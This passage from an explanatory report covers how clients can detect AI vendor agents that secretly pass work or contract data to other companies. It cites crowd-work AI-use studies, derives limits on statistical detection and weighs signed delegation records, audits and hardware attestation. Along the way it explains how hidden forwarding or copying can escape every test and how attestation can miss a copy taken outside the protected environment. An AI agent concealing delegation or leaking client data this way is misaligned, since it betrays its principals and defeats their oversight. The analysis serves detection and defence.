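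In tests, the classifier was right 99% of the time, or 97% when the abstracts were new to it. It flagged 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) when the threshold was a 50% probability of AI use, and 15 (33%) when the threshold was about 98%. The range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. The sampling error is larger than that range, and the two 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

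The researchers also recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting, which the classifier didn't use. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter threshold. Five correct results are still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45%. Workers who pasted text might only have been rearranging the original abstract, but their summaries would then share a lot of text with it. The classifier flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had less than 10% overlap with the abstract.

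A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on another platform, Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They calculated the rate of language model use in three ways, one of which corrected for the classifier's errors, and got 33% to 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others.

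The researchers then divided 720 more workers among nine sets of conditions. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image reduced the estimated rate of AI use from about 28% to 16%. They note that such measures can also make detection harder, because blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues.

Later studies show how much the rate depends on the task and the platform. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged respondents who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, but the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents came from closely related internet addresses.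 Some may have been working together, so the answers may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

The rate of likely AI text also varies widely between online survey companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool.

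The best evidence so far comes from the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched these histories to the workers' 712,930 submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of them had done so at least once, 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

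These results are compatible with the 2023 estimates, which came from summarising medical abstracts, a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The 712,930 submissions covered more than 127,000 studies of many kinds. The study could also have missed some AI use, because most of the workers used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't collect.

The difference between 68% and 1% matters for vendor agents too. The share of vendors that have ever passed work on could be high even if the share of tasks passed on is tiny. A client that wants to know whether a vendor delegated a particular contract needs the share of tasks. If a test has 90% detection and 5% false positives, a flag is right about 90% of the time at a base rate of 33%, but only 15% of the time at a base rate of 1%.

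The researchers who had hired these workers learned almost nothing from ordinary review about which submissions were assisted. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

### Why a group's rate is easier to estimate

A test that makes many mistakes about individuals can still give a good estimate for a group, because the researcher can subtract the expected number of mistakes:

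true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 300 of 1,000 workers. The estimated share who secretly delegated is (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 29%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The 300 flagged workers should include about 35 who did not secretly delegate, but the calculation can't show which ones. Testing 10,000 workers would make the estimated share more precise without making any single flag more reliable.

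Sehgal and colleagues used several methods, including a list experiment, which gives a group's rate while revealing nothing about individuals. Each person reads several statements and reports only how many are true. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement, in this case that they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The difference between the two groups' average counts is the share of people for whom that statement is true. The result was 14%, close to the 11% who admitted it when asked directly.

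*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) also avoids individual verdicts, but because detectors for single documents were unstable. To estimate how much AI had contributed to peer reviews at AI conferences, the researchers measured how often words occur in human reviews and in AI-generated ones. They then found the mixture of the two that best matched the conference reviews as a whole, and checked the method on sets whose true mixture they knew.

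Detection of AI writing from a single text has since improved, and *Frontier models need only one text* reports that the best models rarely mistake a fully human document for AI writing. That result is less useful for judging vendor agents, because an AI model writes the report whether or not the vendor passes the work on.

The correction also works only if the error rates are right. In the identity check by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed. The corrected share of substitutions is about 47% with Zhang's error rates, but about 23% with the higher false-positive rate that Fang and colleagues found for the same classifier.

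More reliable error rates require cases where the truth is known. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, researchers gave 12 detection tests to two known groups, AI agents and people they had verified in person, as well as to respondents on seven survey platforms. A comparable study of vendor agents would need some vendors proven to do all their own work and some proven to delegate it.

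### How sure a client should be before acting

The right threshold depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. A client should act when the probability of hidden delegation is greater than:

harm from acting wrongly ÷ (harm from acting wrongly + harm from failing to act)

If wrongly ending a contract would do nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the client should be at least 90% sure before ending it. The harm ratios below are illustrative, and a client with very sensitive data might choose others.

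| Decision | Harm from acting wrongly compared with failing to act | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the vendor | 1 to 19 | 5% | 1 |
| Open an audit | 1 to 3 | 25% | About 6 |
| End the contract | 9 to 1 | 90% | About 170 |
| Accuse the vendor publicly | 99 to 1 | 99% | About 1,900 |

Asking the vendor whether the agent delegated work takes little effort and requires no test result. An admission is valuable evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who hire crowd workers, similarly describes open disclosure as the clearest basis for action, since many signs of AI use are impossible to verify.

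A denial is much weaker evidence. In the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of 31 workers who had clearly used AI admitted it. If vendors who hid delegation admitted it at the same rate, and honest vendors always denied delegating, a denial would lower the probability that a flagged agent had secretly delegated from 49% to 38%.

The client should finish its tests before questioning the vendor, because a vendor that knows about the tests may change its behaviour. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers during their audit.

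If a test has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, a flag is 18 times as likely when the vendor has secretly delegated the work as when it hasn't. That is enough to justify an audit if the contract allows one. Auditing an honest vendor mostly just costs money and causes some ill will, and the audit may produce the vendor's own records of where it sent the work.

The same flag is far from enough to justify ending a contract for breach. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, its likelihood ratio is 90. A second flag with a ratio of 18 would raise the combined ratio to 1,620, but only if the two signals had no common cause. If the contract lets the client leave without giving a reason, a wrong decision does less harm, so the client can act on a lower probability that the agent delegated the work.

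A public accusation needs the most evidence, since a false one could drive away an honest vendor's other customers. At a 5% base rate, even a combined ratio of 1,620 gives a probability of just under 99%. Fang and colleagues describe their method as a screening tool and say that finding the cause of a mismatch requires independent evidence. They published the results of their reseller audit without naming the platforms.

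## What can inputs and outputs never establish?

Sometimes sub-delegation changes nothing that the client can observe, and then no test can detect it, however much data the client collects. Even a client that correctly concludes that a vendor passed work on usually cannot tell who received its data or whether the recipient kept it.

### Why identical observations defeat every test

Suppose one vendor agent reviews every contract itself and another involves a second company. The manufacturer can run any test on either agent.

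1. Call everything the manufacturer observes during a job the transcript. It includes the report, any error messages, the response time, the bill and any visits to planted links.
2. A test is a rule that turns a transcript into a verdict, either "flag" or "clear". The rule may be complicated or partly random, but it can't use anything that the transcript leaves out.
3. Suppose both agents produce every possible transcript with the same probability. The rule must then flag both equally often. If it flags 5% of the honest agent's jobs, it also flags 5% of the other agent's, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is one.
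4. Suppose this stays true for each new request, whatever the manufacturer has already asked and received. A record of a thousand jobs then has the same probability under both agents, and any rule applied to the whole record flags both equally often.

If the manufacturer thinks the two agents are equally likely before testing, its best test will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

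A client can't get around this by asking clever questions. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the interrogator in Turing's imitation game could choose each question based on the previous answers, while someone judging a finished essay can't ask anything. A client can question a vendor agent, which helps if some question tends to get different answers from the two agents, but the assumption in the fourth step rules out any such question.

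Two agents can easily match this exactly if they differ only in whether the data is later copied. Suppose the vendor's agent reviews a contract and returns the report. An hour later, another of the vendor's programs sends the contract to a second company, which stores it. The manufacturer had the report, the response time and the bill before the copy existed, so the copy can't have affected them. By Anthropic's account, Xiaomi did something similar when it replayed finished conversations to Claude.

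As in that case, storing a copy isn't strictly sub-delegation, but the client's data has left the vendor either way.

Real delegation can come close to the same situation, for example when a vendor moves a model to another company's servers and keeps the same settings. Response times may change slightly, but as the discussion of distance bounding showed, they can't reveal where the work took place.

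A copy becomes detectable only if its recipient does something the manufacturer can see, such as opening a planted link or publishing the text.

### A ceiling on what one output can show

Most delegation probably changes the outputs at least slightly. The total variation distance between the honest agent's outputs and the delegating agent's limits how well any test can tell the two apart.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on the AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a detector gives every output a suspicion score. Its AUROC is the probability that a random output from the delegating agent gets a higher score than a random output from the honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector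 reaches 1. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan and colleagues studied how well anyone can distinguish AI writing from human writing, but their proof holds for any two distributions, including the output distributions of two vendor agents.

The limit follows from the definition of TV. Two agents' probabilities for the same event can differ by at most TV, and "the detector flags this output" is an event. Therefore:

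detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Plotted against the false-positive rate, the highest possible detection rate starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area under this line is the unit square minus a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. That area is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which matches the formula above.

Sadasivan and colleagues note that an AUROC above 0.9 requires a total variation distance (TV) of more than about 0.5, and that a TV below 0.2 keeps the AUROC under 0.7. A detector that catches 90% of cases with a 1% false-positive rate needs a TV of at least 0.89.

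The highest possible AUROC for judging an agent from a single output falls quickly as the vendor forwards less of its work. If the vendor forwards a share f, and d is the total variation distance between its own outputs and the second company's, then the distance between the vendor's outputs with and without forwarding is TV = f × d. The table gives the highest possible AUROC.

| Share of work passed on (f) | Ceiling if d = 0.5 | Ceiling if d = 0.9 |
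|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.875 | 0.995 |
| 20% | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| 5% | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.509 |

Suppose the vendor's own agent calls a type of clause "risky" half the time, and the second company's model always does. The distance between them is 0.5. If the vendor forwards 5% of its contracts, the manufacturer will see "risky" in 52.5% of reports instead of 50%, so a single "risky" report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

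Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. When the two sources are equally likely in advance, the best possible detector is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. For a TV of 0.025, that is 48.75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A better algorithm can get closer to this limit but can't beat it, because the limit comes from the overlap between the two agents' outputs.

### What more outputs can add

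A client usually has more than one output to examine, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. If the TV for one output is above zero, the TV between sets of independent outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. A client that collects enough independent outputs can therefore make its error rates as low as it likes. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one.

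The two results don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues' formula limits what can be learned from one observation, and a set of a thousand outputs counts as one observation with its own total variation distance.

The client can need many outputs, though. In Chakraborty and colleagues' result, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If a vendor goes from forwarding everything to forwarding 5%, TV falls to a twentieth, and the client needs about 400 times as many outputs. In the "risky" example, the manufacturer would need about 4,200 answers to tell 52.5% from 50% with 90% power at the 5% significance level. At 50 contracts per working day, collecting them would take about four months. The manufacturer would need fewer answers if the second company's model sometimes gave ones that the vendor's own agent almost never gives.

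This reply also depends on conditions that a client may not be able to meet.

The agent must not change while the client collects its sample, because an ordinary update that raised the vendor's own rate of "risky" answers from 50% to 52.5% would look exactly like forwarding. Fang and colleagues' retests of GLM-5 show that a model's answers can change within months.

The client also needs more outputs if they aren't independent. Many of the manufacturer's contracts probably come from the same few templates, and an agent that misjudges one contract may misjudge others from the same template. Suppose the contracts fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group. The standard statistical correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, raising it from 4,200 to about 23,000.

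Finally, the client needs a known reference. The 4,200 answers are enough only if the manufacturer already knows that the vendor's agent, working alone, would say "risky" exactly half the time. Schnell argues that neither human nor AI writing has a single fixed distribution, so a general detector has to separate two whole families of sources. Vendor agents present the same difficulty because honest ones run on many models with many system prompts, and one of them may well say "risky" 52.5% of the time. If so, the client could confirm the 52.5% rate with unlimited sampling but could never tell whether forwarding caused it.

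A vendor may also treat test requests differently from real ones, so a result from tests may not apply to the client's ordinary work.

Chakraborty and colleagues exclude the case in which the two distributions are identical, which they consider unlikely for human and machine writing because people write in such different ways. With copied data, however, the distributions are identical because the copy plays no part in producing the report.

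More samples also can't settle whether the vendor forwarded a particular contract, because the manufacturer normally gets only one report on each. If d is 0.5, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the vendor's own reports can catch at most 51% of the reports on forwarded contracts, however many other reports the manufacturer has studied. The exception is when the vendor forwards contracts in a regular pattern. For example, if the manufacturer discovers that the vendor forwards every long contract, it can tell which contracts were forwarded from their length.

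### What a correct finding leaves open

Suppose a test flags the vendor and is right. The manufacturer then knows that someone else did some of the work, but several things remain unknown:

- Which company received the contracts. A test may identify a model, but several companies can host the same one, as with the Kimi model behind Cursor's Composer 2.
- How many companies were involved. The second company could have passed a contract to a third and returned the answer unchanged. It would have added nothing to the report that a test could find.
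- Which part of the task the vendor passed on. It may have sent one difficult clause, or the whole contract with its prices.
- What data the recipient kept. A company that deletes a contract the same night and one that stores it for years can return the same answer.
- Whether the vendor had permission. That depends on its agreement with the manufacturer, which may allow subcontractors in general terms.

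Inputs and outputs also leave it unclear who caused a particular error. Suppose the report misses a clause that makes the manufacturer liable for unlimited damages. The second company's model may have overlooked the clause. The vendor's agent may instead have dropped the model's warning while rewriting the findings, or cut off the part of the contract containing the clause before sending it. The manufacturer would get the same report in all three cases.

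Even a full record of the work may not establish what caused a bad result. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of four AI agents that pass tasks to one another, with one agent secretly malicious. They gave an auditor built on a language model complete records of the work. When the malicious agent had slipped a false intermediate result into the chain, the auditor blamed the right agent 83% of the time. Unlike a client with a disappointing report, the auditor could assume that something had gone wrong and knew that at most one agent was to blame.

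### Evidence from outside the exchange

Four kinds of evidence could answer some of these questions, but each requires the client to trust someone.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Whom the client must trust | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed delegation records | Who released an output, and which handoffs the parties recorded | The companies that hold the signing keys, the software that signs, and whoever keeps the list of valid keys | Handoffs that the parties left out |
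| Audit rights | What the vendor's logs, invoices and systems contain | The auditor, and the vendor to have kept complete records | Transfers that the vendor never logged, and what happened at other companies |
| Downstream confirmation | That a particular company received a particular text | That company and its records | Every company that the client didn't ask |
| Hardware attestation | Which code and model ran in a protected part of a computer | The chip maker, and whoever checked the code | Everything outside the protected part |

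### Signed delegation records

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. Laws and colleagues use signatures to build a record of a task as it moves between agents. The client signs the task along with a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then adds a signed message with its result, the work that remains and the name of the next agent. The message also includes a short code, called a hash, that is computed from the previous message and changes if anyone alters that message's text. The last agent returns the whole chain to the client.

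With such a record, the manufacturer could see which companies had worked on a contract, in what order, and what each had passed on. It could also detect an altered or missing step, or an agent that wasn't on its list.

The record reduces privacy because each agent passes the entire chain to the next. A company that needed only one clause would also receive the original task and all the earlier results.

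Signatures also can't settle every dispute. If one company says a message arrived with an invalid signature and the sender denies it, the auditor can't tell which is lying and has to suspect both. Across the 13 kinds of attack that Laws and colleagues tried, the agents' own checks and the auditor together identified the malicious agent 98% of the time, but for four kinds they could only narrow the blame to two agents. None of the attacks involved secretly sending the task to an outside company.

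That omission matters for a client worried about its data. An agent could fork a task, sending one version along the recorded chain and another elsewhere. The protocol can detect a fork if both versions reach an honest agent or the client. Laws and colleagues point out that a branch that reaches neither can't affect the result. That may reassure a client who cares only about the answer, but such a branch could still carry a secret copy of a contract.

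*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses a different weakness. If only the company that receives work signs the record of a handoff, someone who steals that company's key can claim that any other company sent the work. The paper's design requires both companies to sign. In a trial with 30 tasks, every genuine record passed the checks, and the design rejected a claim made with only the receiver's key. The average job took 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without records. All the services ran on one computer, so the trial doesn't show how the design would perform between real companies.

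The design also produces a signed receipt for each output. The receipt shows only that a company's system released a certain text, not that the company's own model wrote it, or that the text is safe or complies with the client's rules. The vendor in the contract example could sign a valid receipt for findings that the second company produced. If the vendor signed as though it had worked alone, and the second company stayed silent, the manufacturer would have no handoff to check. Two dishonest companies could also sign a record of a handoff that never took place.

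Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a record makes people less dependent on intermediaries only if nobody has tampered with it and others can check its claims. Signatures largely address tampering. But the manufacturer cares most about the claim that nobody else was involved, which it can't check from the signatures of the companies that were involved.

A signed record can help show whether delegation was permitted. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signed mandates that state whether an agent may pass its authority to others and how many levels deep the delegation may go. Each new mandate can only keep or narrow the permissions above it. For example, if an action needs human confirmation at the top of the chain, no agent further down can make it automatic. A checker must verify every mandate in the chain. The manufacturer could then compare a recorded handoff with what it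 had agreed to, although this check would again miss an unrecorded handoff.

Ordinary vendors may not offer such records yet. In March, *AIP* (2026) reported finding no implemented protocol that combined transferable permissions, detailed rules and records of who completed the work across MCP and A2A. The paper proposes its own protocol for agents that use those standards.

### Audit rights

An agreement with the vendor can give the client, or an independent auditor, the right to inspect the vendor's records. The auditor could look at the settings that determine where each contract goes, the logs of outgoing connections, and the invoices from other companies. Invoices are especially useful because another company wrote them, and a vendor that wanted to hide its supplier would also have to hide the payments.

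An audit could answer most of the questions a test leaves open. The auditor could identify the supplier, see which contracts it received, and find the agreement on how long it may keep them. If the vendor saved the supplier's findings, the auditor could also check whether they included the missing clause.

The result still depends on what the vendor recorded. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent that took five actions within a short time in a document store and a chat program. Grouping the actions by time suggests one job, grouping them by program suggests two, and grouping them by the labels that link related requests suggests five. Even with this complete log from an honest vendor, the auditor wouldn't know which actions belonged to the manufacturer's contract.

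They propose labelling each action as it happens, which requires a gateway between the agent and its tools. They acknowledge that an action that bypasses the gateway leaves "no direct signal". At best, an auditor might notice that expected activity is missing from the record.

Audit rights also tend to stop at the vendor, because the manufacturer has no agreement with the second company. The manufacturer could inspect that company only if the vendor had secured the right in its own agreement. Otherwise, an audit of the vendor might show that a contract reached the second company, but not whether that company deleted it or sent it on.

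### Confirmation from the downstream provider

The second company can confirm the handoff directly. Its records of the manufacturer's contract and the time it arrived would be strong evidence that the company received the text. Anthropic's account of the Kimi and DeepSeek requests is evidence of this kind, although Anthropic first had to work out who was behind the accounts that sent them.

The manufacturer first has to know which company to ask. Sending the contract to a company to find out whether it has a copy would give it one. If the manufacturer planted a unique string in the contract, it can instead ask whether the company has that string.

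A provider's "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes". The provider may have deleted its records, or it may want to protect its customer. Even if the manufacturer asked fifty providers and all truthfully said no, the vendor could have used another.

Confirmation is most convincing when it matches the vendor's own records. If the vendor's log and the second company's log show the same text at the same time, a mistake at one company is unlikely to explain the match. The manufacturer still has to trust the second company's claim that it has since deleted the contract.

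### Hardware attestation and the copy it can miss

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip measures the code and the model's weights inside the environment and signs the result. The client compares the measurement with the one it expects from the claimed model.

This can establish whether a service runs exactly the model it names or a compressed copy, which is hard to determine by testing wording. Cai and colleagues consider it the most robust defence against a provider that tries to avoid detection. The client has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word about its model.

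The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip, the protected environment cut tokens per second by about 3% with 64 requests at a time and by 15% with one. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Providers need suitable hardware and have to offer attestation to customers, who need open software and published measurements to check it against.

A valid attestation doesn't rule out that the contract was also sent elsewhere. Suppose the manufacturer uploads a contract to the vendor's ordinary web server. The server decrypts the contract and sends one copy to another company and a second to the attested model. The model reviews the contract as the vendor promised, and the chip's signature is genuine. The attestation doesn't cover the web server, which was outside the protected environment.

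To rule out that copy, the manufacturer would have to encrypt the contract so that only the protected environment could open it. Cai and colleagues say that, with the right settings, such environments can also keep a user's input private. The environment would have to contain every program that reads the contract, including the agent's tools and the step that rewrites the findings. Someone the manufacturer trusts would also have to inspect the code to confirm that it doesn't send the contract anywhere else.
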